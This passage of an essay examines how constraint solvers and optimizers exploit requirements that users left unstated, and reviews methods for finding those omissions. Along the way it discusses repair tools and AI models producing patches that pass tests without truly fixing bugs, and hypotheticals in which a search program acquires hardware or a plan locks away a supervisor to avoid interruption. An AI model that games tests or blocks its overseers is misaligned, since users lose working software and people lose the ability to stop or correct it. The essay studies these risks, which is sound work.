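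This is one laboratory's summary of its experience in the 1990s, not a survey, and it covers first runs, when designs and formulas are at their roughest. It doesn't show how often synthesized controllers misbehave. But these specialists worked on circuits where mistakes are expensive, and about one in five of their formulas initially gave them no information about what they wanted to know.

### Treating silence as "no"

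In the cases so far, an unstated requirement does not constrain the solver. In some systems, an omission has a stronger effect because the program infers something from it.

Prolog's usual form of "not" works like this. The manager could extend her program with the rule

```
available(W,D) :- worker(W), \+ leave(W,D).
```

where the symbol `\+` means "cannot be proved". Prolog looks for a record that worker W is on leave on day D. If it finds none, the condition succeeds, and W counts as available. Keith Clark's paper of 1978 gave this rule its name, *negation as failure*. If the manager never entered Ana's leave, the program concludes that Ana is available on Wednesday. In ordinary logic nothing would follow, because the absence of a record doesn't prove that Ana is free.

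The convention of treating anything unlisted as nonexistent saves a lot of work when the list is complete. A railway timetable lists only the trains that run, so passengers rightly assume that an unlisted train doesn't exist. The same assumption causes trouble when a program applies it to a list that contains only what someone remembered to include.

APT has a rule of this sort for removing unneeded packages. It records which packages a user asked for and which were installed automatically because another package needed them. When nothing needs an automatic package any more, APT offers to remove it. According to the change list for version 2.9.3 on Launchpad, APT's new solver is more aggressive about this. Older versions kept a spare version of gcc, a compiler that translates source code into runnable software, because the tool libtool accepts any compiler. The new solver keeps only the strongest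 candidate and offers the spare for removal. Because APT records requests but not use, it may offer to remove a spare that a programmer has used every day for a year but never asked APT to install.

The same solver protects packages that users did request. Version 2.9.3 doesn't offer them for removal, and a June 2025 change listed by Debian stops the solver from removing them unless necessary. A missing mark therefore has more effect than it used to.

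Planners similarly treat anything missing from an action's list of effects as unchanged. Without this convention, whoever describes "Ana hands Caro the key" would have to add that the lights stay on, that Ben stays in the office, and so on for everything else the action doesn't change. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969, and it became known as the frame problem.

The assumption hides any effect missing from the description. If opening the outside door sets off an alarm, but the action "Caro enters" doesn't mention it, the planner finds the two-step plan and predicts a quiet office. A plan checker accepts the plan because it uses the same list of effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Sandhya Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2021) gives a more realistic example of a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full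 speed and soaks the people on the pavement, because its model doesn't connect speed, puddles and pedestrians.

The model includes other side effects, but the goal doesn't rule them out. When Ana hands over the key, the action's description correctly specifies that she no longer has it. If she needs it to lock up in the evening, the planner has enough information to predict the problem, but nobody specified that she must still be able to lock up. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), Toryn Klassen and colleagues use this information to make the planner prefer plans that leave other people able to do what they could do before. This would favour a plan in which Caro gives the key back. It would not help with the alarm, because the model doesn't include it.

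### Passing the tests

Programmers rarely have a complete formal specification of their software. They have tests, each of which gives an input and a condition the output must meet, and a program that passes them all may still be wrong. Suppose the programmer with the faulty averaging program asks for a repair that makes the computed average of any two numbers from 0 to 255 lie between them. One valid repair is to return the first number and ignore the second. This meets the requirement for all 65,536 pairs, because the first number always lies between itself and the second.

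In the 2000s and early 2010s, researchers built systems that repaired software by trying small changes until the program passed its tests. One of the best known, GenProg, reportedly repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard re-examined these results in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They found that patches for only 18 of the 55 bugs passed the tests. Most of the others had been accepted because the scripts that ran the tests were faulty. For one program, the scripts checked only whether it exited with the success code and ignored its output. GenProg had correctly repaired two of the 18 bugs.

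Most of the patches that passed did so by deleting functionality. If a program crashes while handling a feature, and the tests check that it doesn't crash but not that the feature works, then deleting the feature satisfies the tests. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that could only delete functionality. It produced passing patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, which was at least as good as GenProg.

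AI systems now write far better patches than these, and researchers still use tests to score them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether patches that pass are good enough for a project to accept. METR evaluates AI systems, and SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source projects, with tests to check each repair. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of those projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the patches had passed the tests.

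The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so part of any rejection rate is disagreement among maintainers. METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes a corrected score of 50%. After the correction, the models' success rates were still about 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

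Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem or contained bugs, and others broke code elsewhere. Many fixed the problem but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. A user who only wants the bug gone may accept such a patch, but a maintainer who has to work with the code for years won't.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had wrongly rejected a patch on only one of those problems, in the maintainers' judgment. In this small sample, the tests were too loose far more often than they were too strict.

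An earlier comparison by METR, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), covered 18 tasks and one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR's reviewers judged none of its patches ready to merge. Task size may explain part of the difference between the two studies, since the human solutions changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

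Both results are about a first attempt. A human programmer normally revises a patch after the maintainer comments on it, but the models had no such chance. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the 2026 study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. Models attempting SWE-bench also don't see the tests. They work from a description of the problem, and the tests are run only on the result, whereas GenProg searched for any patch that would pass. Half of the models' passing patches were unacceptable even though no search had targeted the gaps in the tests.

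### When the fault lies in the choosing

Suppose the manager needs a new four-digit code for the shop door each month and asks a solver for any code that differs from last month's. A solver that tries small numbers first returns 0000, then 0001, then 0000 again. The acceptance condition holds, because every code in S is acceptable by itself, and 0000 is no worse than 4831. But a thief can predict the solver's choices, so the lock is useless. The manager also needs the choice to be unpredictable, which is a requirement on how the solver chooses rather than on what it returns.

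A program can also reveal a secret through its choice of solution. Let h be a confidential value, either 0 or 1, and suppose the specification lets a program return any member of S, whatever h is. One program picks a solution at random, without using h. Another returns one particular solution when h = 0 and a different one when h = 1. Both refine the specification, but anyone who knows how the second program works can learn h from its output, so refinement can destroy secrecy.

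A similar problem occurred in computer networks. A message sent over Ethernet must contain at least 46 bytes of data, so the sending computer pads shorter messages. The receiver discards the padding, so its contents make no difference to the receiver. In 2003 Ofir Arkin and Josh Anderson, of the security firm @stake, reported in *EtherLeak* that many computers filled the space with whatever was in memory, which could include pieces of earlier messages to other people. These messages still had a valid length and arrived. The requirement was not entirely missing, since an Internet standard recommended padding with zeros.

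Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements in *Hyperproperties* (2010). A hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of a program's possible runs, and we can't test it by looking at each run separately. Fairness over repeated runs looks similar, but a specification that covers the whole month can require everyone to work. A longer specification doesn't make the door codes any safer, because a solver could find a year's worth of different codes at once, and a thief with the same program would have the same list.

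This exposes a gap in the test of swapping one correct solver for another. If thieves are equally unlikely to know either code, 4831 is no better on the lock than 0000, so the manager would not prefer another solver's code. Her complaint is about how the solver chose, so the test works only if she can also compare the two solvers' ways of choosing.

### Whose fault, and whose feature?

After Sebastian lost his desktop, readers commenting on GamingOnLinux argued about who was responsible. Some said that anyone who types "Yes, do as I say!" beneath a warning has only himself to blame. Others thought APT had made the warning too easy to miss in a long block of text, and one put 90% of the fault on APT and 10% on the broken Steam package. The same argument arises for every kind of omission described above.

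The case for holding the user responsible is strong when only she could have known about the requirement. No designer can guess that Ana is away on Wednesday. To be consistent, a user who claims the optimization as hers when the result is good, because her specification set the standard, should also accept responsibility for the result when that standard turns out to be too low.

A user is entitled to claim only what her specification fixed, and she often writes very little of that specification. Sebastian contributed one clause, the request for Steam. Packagers he had never met wrote the dependencies, which determined what he would lose by making that request. He could not reasonably have listed everything he wanted to keep. Prakash observes that even technically experienced people get used to confirming things as part of the procedure.

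Designers, on the other hand, know that users will leave requirements out and that the solver's defaults will then determine the result. They are also much better placed to supply the requirements that nearly everyone shares. APT's developers protected every user's essential packages in one release. Designers also know that internal changes can affect what users get. In the 31 January 2026 entry of Debian's changelog for APT, the developers warned that a new way of drawing inferences "may cause some changes to the solver result". A designer who can foresee such changes and goes ahead to make the solver faster or simpler has some responsibility for the outcome. That responsibility is limited because designers can't foresee private requirements, and each protection they add gets in the way of somebody like Glaser.

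The unwanted feature may also be something nobody chose. Nobody decided that the computer would be better without a desktop. The desktop was removed because a package was missing from a server and other packages had strict dependencies. *Just Another Linus Tech Tips Response*, a blog post about the affair, concludes that neither Sebastian nor Pop!_OS was entirely to blame. Sometimes the people involved can't even find the cause. In Launchpad's *Apt deletes ubuntu-desktop during dist-upgrade*, a user whose desktop had disappeared during an upgrade wrote that he didn't know which package was responsible. APT's maintainer suspected a recent change to APT, but thought it was probably too late to recover the data he needed to be sure.

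Nobody seems to have wanted this result, but someone could probably have prevented it. Unlike Ben's cold, the loss of the desktop was foreseeable. The screen showed that the desktop would be removed, and according to the same blog post, people had known about the Steam fault since at least 30 September, about a week before Sebastian's installation.

Swapping the solver helps show where such a feature came from. Any solver that fulfilled the request for Steam would have removed the desktop, so the removal came from the specification, which Sebastian and the packagers had each written part of. Another solver installed python-simpy without removing anything, so the 414 removals came from apt-get's defaults. This tells us whom to ask for a fix, but it doesn't show that apt-get's designers were optimizing for an empty computer. Similarly, the person who listed the staff alphabetically wasn't optimizing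 for Caro's absence, which would be a programmer's own doing only if he had put her last on purpose.

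## Does a more powerful solver make a missing requirement more dangerous?

No solver could have installed Steam on Sebastian's computer and kept his desktop, because the only solution left the desktop out. A much slower solver might have run out of time and left the desktop in place. A more powerful solver may search faster, return the best solution where an older program returned any solution, or handle specifications that describe far more of the world. These improvements often arrive together, but they have very different effects on how dangerous a missing requirement is.

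### Faster search

A faster search can't change the solution set S. If the manager forgets Ana's leave, the same eight rotas put Ana on duty that Wednesday, whether the solver takes a microsecond or a week. A faster program may return a different rota, but there is no general reason to expect a worse one.

Speed does affect which specifications people can use. Suppose a hospital wants a three-month schedule for 200 nurses and keeps adding requirements. A slow solver returns "UNKNOWN", so the planner drops some of the requirements. A fast solver finds one of the few schedules that meet every requirement. Those schedules may share an odd feature that makes them possible, such as giving one nurse every night shift. That feature would result from the combined requirements, but the planner would never have seen such a schedule with the slow solver.

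### Satisfying and optimizing

Suppose the manager of the four-day rota wants everyone to get a turn but hasn't written this down. Of the 24 rotas, six leave somebody out. She asks the solver to give Ana, her most experienced worker, as many days as possible. Ana can work at most two of the four days, and ten rotas give her two. Four of those ten leave somebody out. She then asks the solver to break ties by giving Ben as many days as possible. Only Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben and Ben-Ana-Ben-Ana remain, and both leave Caro out.

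| Request | Best rotas | Rotas that leave somebody out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rota | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| Most days for Ana | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Most days for Ana, then for Ben | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Longest rest between anyone's shifts | 6 | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows that an objective can also help with a requirement it doesn't include. If the manager maximizes the shortest rest that anyone gets between two shifts, the best possible value is two days off. Only rotas such as Ana-Ben-Caro-Ana achieve this, and every one of them uses all three workers.

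Let S* be the solutions in S with the best score. Since S* is part of S, optimizing never introduces an unacceptable solution, and the worst rota in S* is no worse than the worst in S. Optimizing is risky for users whose specification allows some bad solutions and who have been getting good ones by luck. If a manager draws her rota at random, the two requests about Ana and Ben raise the chance of leaving someone out from one in four to a certainty. They change nothing for a manager whose program tries names alphabetically, because it returns Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben in each of the first three rows.

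### Why optimizers push things to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When an objective depends on only some of a system's variables, he wrote, the optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. On the rota, let a, b and c be the number of days that Ana, Ben and Caro work, so that a + b + c = 4. The manager's objective includes only a and b. Any day Caro works could go to Ana or Ben instead, so the solver sets c to zero.

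Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible value, and all of them draw on limited resources. A machine maximizes an objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest. If the machine settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its lowest value there. Otherwise, the machine could lower an ignored attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the objective, and get a better score.

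One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. None of the four values can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with 5 on each. If the designers maximize only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1.

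Russell wrote "often", and the pattern can fail in several ways. A variable may have no effect on the objective. If the rota also recorded which of two identical keys each worker carries, every choice of key would give the same score, and the solver's defaults would determine the choice. A variable may also rise with the objective, as fairness did when the manager maximized rest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that even when an ignored attribute falls to its minimum, the result "may not even be suboptimal". To guarantee harm, they must assume that some ignored attribute has a low enough minimum and that every large change to the world ends in a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how much the minimum matters. In his example, happiness x and beauty y are equally valuable, neither can be negative, and limited resources require 2ˣ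 + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing happiness alone leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though beauty falls to zero.

An objective can include everything that matters and still fail if it gets the trade-offs wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine a restaurant's purchasing program whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it gives too much weight to the number of meals, the highest-scoring plan may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up satisfaction completely.

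They also ask how inaccurate a score must be before optimizing it is certain to produce the worst outcome. If the user considers no outcome perfect, one error is enough, because the score can rate the worst outcome above all the others. In their railway example, a program sets two switches, so there are four possible outcomes. It scores three correctly but gives a collision the top score, so it causes a collision. The more outcomes the user considers perfect, the more errors it takes. Suppose the manager considers the 18 rotas that use everyone to be perfect, and some of the other six to be worse than others. The score would have to be wrong about at least 19 of the 24 rotas to make the worst one certain, since any perfect rota that kept its top score could still win or tie. A user who is happy with many solutions is therefore much better protected, but a single error could still put the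 worst rota level with the 18 perfect ones, and the result would then depend on how the solver breaks ties.

Cross and colleagues prove only that such disastrous scores exist. They say one of their constructions is "not particularly natural", and they don't estimate how often a real designer would arrive at such a score.

### Describing more of the world

A faster solver or an added objective cannot make the rota program close the shop, because each day must be assigned one of three workers. Suppose the manager buys a better program and uses it to decide opening days as well, by adding "closed" to the possible values for each day. Nobody may work two days running, as before, but the shop may be closed for any number of days in a row. The number of satisfying solutions rises from 24 to 142, and in 118 of them the shop is closed for at least one day. If she asks for the lowest wage bill, the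 only best solution is to close on all four days.

She had never written down that the shop must open, because her choice of variables had guaranteed it. This is the most serious of the three changes. A narrow specification leaves out most of the world, and the solver can't alter those parts by choosing different values. Each addition to the specification gives the solver something new to vary, and the user may need new requirements to keep that part fixed.

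*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an extreme case, an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If a user specifies that a coin should land heads and then tosses it, the user sees heads. We can think of the pump as a constraint solver whose variables are everything that can happen next. Its specification consists of the laws of physics and the user's condition. The pump makes its solution happen instead of just printing it.

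In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and his mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't process language, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has a Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it. He reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him first. Like the delivery robot that blocks the corridor, the pump satisfies a condition by removing whatever would have violated it.

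The story combines a description of the whole world with an objective, and some invented numbers can separate their effects. Suppose firefighters have a one-in-ten chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a one-in-10,000 chance of throwing her 100 metres. A pump that only requires her to be outside keeps both futures, so rescue remains 1,000 times as likely as the explosion. Now suppose the user rewards distance, which makes the pump 10,000 times as likely to keep the explosion as the rescue. The explosion is then ten times as likely as the rescue. Dropping the objective would help a lot, but only if there are likely ways for her to get out safely. If no firefighters are near, most of the futures in which she leaves the building may be terrible.

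Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." That is plausible for a device that can change anything, but too strong for most solvers. A few lines are enough to specify a safe four-day rota because the solver can only choose who works when. In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant it takes a great deal of information to state what people value, not that machines would be unable to understand human values, which was a common reading of the post. The amount of information required is a problem for whoever writes the specification, even if the machine could predict every one of her judgments.

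### Can a search start to act like an agent?

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a different worry, about software built as a tool that only finds solutions. A sophisticated program of this kind might plan its own search, including where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. Bostrom argued that in looking for a plan likely to succeed in time, it might come up with one that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it. In the statement quoted above, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell made the related claim that any sufficiently capable intelligent system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources, because both help it with its task.

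If Bostrom is right, a user could give a powerful solver a harmless problem and still be in danger. In *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019), Joar Skalse replied that this argument confuses two kinds of system. One kind solves an optimization problem, as a SAT solver does. The other optimizes its environment by reliably pushing its surroundings towards a certain state, as people do. A system can be one kind without being the other. If someone connected a program for solving linear equations and inequalities to a robot's controls, there would be no reason to expect its answers to push the robot in any particular direction. A simple learning program can come to steer its surroundings without running any optimization algorithm internally. Skalse knew of no good argument that a system of the first kind would turn into the second just by becoming more powerful.

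The solvers described so far support his view. A CDCL solver decides when to restart its search and which values to try first, but all its options concern variables and clauses, not the computer's power switch. A solver a thousand times faster would consider more of the same options.

A commenter on Skalse's post objected that a solver is always optimizing some part of its environment, because it changes the matter inside a computer until that matter represents a solution. On this view, only good engineering confines the effects to that part. Skalse had already addressed this by comparing a computer that solves very large problems with one that solves problems and also tries to stop people from switching it off. Both are physical systems, but they behave differently, and the first may even be the better solver. Another commenter added that every program affects its surroundings, but a system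 of the second kind has to bring about a particular state systematically. A solver that warms the room isn't steering it towards a particular temperature. The objection shows that we can't prove a machine harmless by studying its algorithm alone, because the hardware may have effects that aren't part of the algorithm, but it doesn't show that anything would direct those effects towards a goal.

A commenter on the post also proposed a better version of Bostrom's argument, in which a program searches all possible programs for the one it predicts will deliver an answer soonest. The winner might use the computer's circuits to send radio signals to a nearby router, get money through the internet, and buy faster hardware. This version includes the missing step, because the score depends on events in the world and the search can predict how a program would affect them. The commenter suggested ranking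 programs instead by a fixed formula that estimates their running time, so that a program would gain nothing by acquiring faster hardware. The danger therefore depends on what the search can vary, what it can predict and what its score measures, and a designer can restrict all three.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah described another way a solver could end up steering the world. If someone encoded the world's dynamics as a SAT formula and asked a very powerful solver for actions that achieve a goal, he wrote, the solver would look like the second kind of system. Another commenter asked whether that would still hold if the solver only found plans and didn't carry them out. Shah thought that such a solver felt more like the first kind, and that one that also acted in the world felt like both.

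An ordinary solver could prevent people from interrupting it, as Bostrom feared, without any change to its algorithm. Suppose a formula describes a warehouse, including a supervisor who can cancel deliveries, and the goal is that every parcel leaves by Friday. A plan that locks the supervisor in her office satisfies the formula. The solver returns this plan because the formula makes the supervisor relevant to the goal and doesn't require that she be free to leave, not because the solver has any interest in avoiding interruption. If the warehouse manager reads the plan first, he can reject it, but if machines carry it out automatically, the supervisor is locked in before anyone notices the missing requirement.

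### Random choice among good options

If an optimizer tends to find the strange solutions at the top of its ranking, we could make it stop before it gets there. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called quantilization. MIRI's announcement of her paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market but has no requirement to avoid causing a crash.

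A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary behavior, such as a human trader's. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones until their probabilities under D add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it acts as the trader would in the best 10% of cases. With q = 1, it imitates the trader, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary optimizer.

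Since the quantilizer only rescales the probabilities of the actions it keeps, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) be the cost of action a in ways that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under D,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. The user doesn't have to know what the cost is. The same bound holds for every requirement she may have forgotten.

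On the ten-day rota, 6 of the 1,536 satisfying solutions (about 0.4%) leave somebody out. A solver that maximizes Ana's days and then Ben's always returns one of these six. A quantilizer that starts from a uniform draw and uses q = 0.1 returns one of them at most 3.9% of the time, whatever score the manager gives it. Quantilization is useful only if ordinary behaviour is already fairly safe. On the four-day rota, 25% of the satisfying solutions leave somebody out, so the bound with the same q is 250%, which guarantees nothing.

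*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that quantilizers achieve the highest expected score possible when no action may become more than t times as likely as under D. The optimal method gives the top-scoring actions t times their original probability and the rest none, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. Getting a higher expected score requires a larger t, which weakens the guarantee.

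The guarantee covers only what the quantilizer chooses in a single step. Suppose the manager's program quantilizes each day separately with q = 1/2, ranking Ana first, Ben second and Caro third. On Monday it picks Ana or Ben. On every later day two workers are eligible with equal chances, so the better half is the one who ranks higher, and the program always alternates Ana and Ben. Each daily choice is ordinary, but the program never schedules Caro. To get the bound, the manager would have to quantilize whole rotas, or whole years if she cared about the year.

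An ordinary constraint solver offers no such bound, because with fixed settings it returns the same rota every time, and that rota may be one of the six. But it isn't designed to favour those six. The programmer who dislikes Caro wants a rota without her, and his case is an exception to what was said about speed. Suppose his program draws ten-day rotas at random and returns the first one it finds that leaves her out. Only two of the 1,536 do. If he has time for 100 draws, he succeeds about 12% of the time, and with 10,000 draws he almost always does. A faster computer makes the missing requirement more dangerous here, even though the solution set is the same, because he uses the speed to exploit it. If the manager adds the rule that everyone must work at least once, the programmer can still search for a rota that gives Caro only one day out of ten.

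## How can missing requirements be found before a solution is used?

The manager can't add the rule that everyone must work if she hasn't noticed that it is missing. People who can't list everything they need often spot a fault as soon as they see it, and most methods of finding omissions depend on this. These methods show the user something, such as a number, a few solutions or a question, before anyone acts on the result.

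Suppose a host has six dinner guests and two tables, one by the window and one by the door, with four chairs each. Fay and Gus have just divorced, so she requires them to sit at different tables. A program that counts solutions reports 28 and displays one of them, with Dora, Fay and Hana by the window and Emil, Gus and Ivo by the door. The host had assumed that Emil, who is four, would sit with his mother, Dora. She adds that rule, and the count falls to 12.

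The next solution has Dora, Emil, Fay and Ivo by the window. Ivo uses a wheelchair, and there is a step up to the window table. The host requires Ivo to sit by the door, which leaves six solutions. She reads all six and would be happy with any of them.

Her original specification separated Emil from his mother in 16 of its 28 solutions. She found that out by looking at one of them.

### Counting what is left open

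Counting the solutions can expose a missing requirement if the user knows roughly how many to expect. When the SAT version of the rota lacked the clauses that rule out two people on the same day, it had 72 solutions instead of 24. A manager who had worked out the right number by hand would know that something was wrong, though not what. But few users know what number to expect, and a large count is not a fault in itself, as the colouring problem showed.

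Listing the values each variable can still take is often more useful. For every worker and every day, the program uses the solver to check whether any satisfying rota puts that worker on duty that day. This takes 12 ordinary solver runs and no counting. The answer is yes every time, and a manager who reads "Ana can work on Wednesday" may remember that Ana will be away. The list is short even when there are billions of solutions, but it covers only one variable at a time. It would show that Caro can work on any of the four days, but not that Caro may get none of them.

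### Showing solutions that differ

The manager could also read some complete rotas. The first eight that the Prolog program finds all have Ana on Monday. To show her a wider range, a program can use the solver to find one rota, then another that differs from it on as many days as possible, then a third that differs as much as possible from both.

Somebody has to decide how the program measures the difference between rotas. Ana-Ben-Ana-Ben and Ben-Ana-Ben-Ana differ on every day if the program compares them day by day, yet both leave Caro out. If it instead compared the number of days each person works, its second rota would give Caro two days, and the contrast might make the manager think about fairness.

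Random draws avoid that decision and expose common faults quickly. Ana works on Wednesday in a third of the rotas, so five random draws include at least one such rota 87% of the time. Random draws usually miss rare faults, though. Over ten days, only 0.4% of the satisfying rotas leave somebody out, so five random draws would show her one of these about 2% of the time, while the alphabetical search returns one every time. She should therefore check the rota her own solver will return as well as a random sample.

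### Rules that do no work

Sometimes the user remembers a requirement and writes it down, but it has no effect. Suppose the manager uses the answer set program and adds a line to keep Ana off duty on day 3, which is Wednesday:

```
:- on(3,anna).
```

She has misspelled the name. No worker is called "anna", so the line excludes nothing, and Ana can still be on duty that day.

A program can catch this by removing each rule in turn and checking whether the solutions change. There are 24 solutions with or without the misspelled line. The program can also check a rule without counting, by having the solver search for a solution that breaks that rule and meets all the others. If there is none, the rule has no effect. If the name were spelled correctly, the solver would find one of the eight rotas that have Ana on Wednesday.

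Some idle rules are harmless. If the host requires at least two guests at each table, the rule changes nothing, because six guests and four chairs per table already guarantee it. The program can list the idle rules, but the user has to say which ones she expected to affect the result.

For a conditional rule, the program searches for a solution in which the condition is true. If none exists, the rule can only be satisfied vacuously. Engineers run such vacuity checks on circuits. The same check would expose the problem with the delivery robot that parks across the corridor, by testing whether its controller ever lets the cleaner through.

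Programmers also use mutation testing, in which they make a small change to the program instead of the specification and check whether the program still meets the requirements. If someone had changed the averaging program to return the first number it was given, it would still have met the programmer's requirement, and she would have learned that the requirement was too weak. Mutation testing can reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down, unlike removing rules, which tests only the written ones. But it finds only the omissions that the chosen changes exploit, and many changes that pass are harmless, such as rounding the average up instead of down.

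### Criticising examples

The host's session follows a pattern that Freuder and Richard Wallace studied in a simple "matchmaker" program. The program proposes a solution, and the user either accepts it or names a constraint it breaks. The program adds that constraint and proposes another solution, until the user is satisfied.

In a similar method, example critiquing, users see some items first and react to them. Paolo Viappiani, Boi Faltings and Pearl Pu, at the Swiss university EPFL, tested it on people searching large collections for the item they like best. The usual alternative is a form in which users enter their preferences before the program returns the closest matches. *Stimulating Preference Expression using Suggestions*, which the three wrote with a colleague, notes that users often don't know how to state their preferences in the language the system allows.

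*Evaluating Preference-based Search Tools* reports a user study that compared form-filling with two versions of an example-critiquing tool. The researchers measured decision accuracy, which is how often people end up with the item they like best. Example critiquing was almost three times as accurate as form-filling and took only slightly more effort.

The choice of examples matters too. If a user looking for a flat mentions only price, she will see the cheapest flats. If they are all far from the station, she has nothing to compare them with and may not think to mention distance. In *The Lookahead Principle for Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) propose adding suggestions that are not the best by her stated preferences but would probably become the best if she added one more, such as a slightly more expensive flat beside the station. In *Preference-Based Search Using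 Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, they report that such suggestions led people to express more preferences and improved their chance of finding their favourite item by up to 78%. If that is a relative gain, a 40% chance would rise to about 71% at most.

These effects are large, but the participants were choosing an item from a collection. A person choosing a flat can take in most of what matters from its description, but a planner checking a hospital schedule for 200 nurses has far more to read, so I expect her to miss more.

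If the user needs only one solution, reading it carefully may be enough. If the host understands her seating plan and accepts it, the bad plans that the specification also allows don't affect tonight's dinner. But the manager runs the same specification every Friday, and an updated solver may return a rota she has never seen. To rely on the specification without reading each result, she needs the acceptance condition to hold, and approving one rota doesn't establish that it does.

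### Learning the rules from yes-or-no answers

In example critiquing, the user has to put the missing rule into words, whereas in *constraint acquisition* she only has to say yes or no to examples the program shows her. The program starts with a list of candidate rules and uses her answers to work out which ones she needs.

*Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of the QuAcq algorithm that can query the user about part of a solution as well as a whole one. If the user answers yes, nothing is wrong with the example shown, so the program drops every candidate rule that the example breaks. If the user answers no, the example breaks at least one rule the user needs. The program then queries smaller and smaller parts to find which variables the rule concerns, before identifying the rule itself.

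To learn the four-day rota, it could start with "same worker" and "different workers" as candidates for each of the six pairs of days, or 12 candidates in total. A dash marks a day not included in the question.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Answer | What the program concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana | no | This breaks some rule |
| 2 | Ana | Ana | – | – | no | Monday and Tuesday must differ |
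| 3 | Ana | Ben | Ben | Ben | no | This breaks another rule |
| 4 | Ana | Ben | Ben | – | no | The first three days break it |
| 5 | Ana | – | Ben | – | yes | Tuesday and Wednesday must differ |
| 6 | Ana | Ben | Ana | Ana | no | This breaks another rule |
| 7 | Ana | Ben | Ana | – | yes | Monday and Wednesday may match |
| 8 | Ana | Ben | – | Ana | yes | Wednesday and Thursday must differ |
| 9 | Ana | Ben | Caro | Ben | yes | There are no more rules to find |

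After nine answers, the program has found the manager's three constraints and can verify that it needs no more answers, because every set of candidate rules that agrees with hers has the same solutions. Researchers call this convergence, and none of the other methods guarantees it.

Achieving the guarantee can take many questions. With n variables and m rules to find among b candidates, the number of questions grows no faster than m log n + b. The logarithm comes from halving the example to find the variables involved, and b appears because each yes may remove only one candidate. QuAcq needed about 179 questions for a logic puzzle with 12 variables and 396 candidates, and about 6,942 to learn the rules of Sudoku from 19,440 candidates. At ten seconds each, the Sudoku questions would take a person more than 19 hours to answer. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) still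 names the large number of questions as a main limitation, and introduces a method that starts with a few variables and gradually adds the rest.

A user who is checking for omissions has already written most of the rules, and QuAcq can start from those. When Bessiere and colleagues tested it on a problem about assigning radio frequencies, it took 1,168 questions to find the rules from nothing and 13 when it already had 90% of them. This makes QuAcq a promising way to finish an incomplete specification. However, the researchers removed rules at random from a list they knew to be complete, whereas people tend to forget particular kinds of rules, and a forgotten rule may not be among the candidates QuAcq considers.

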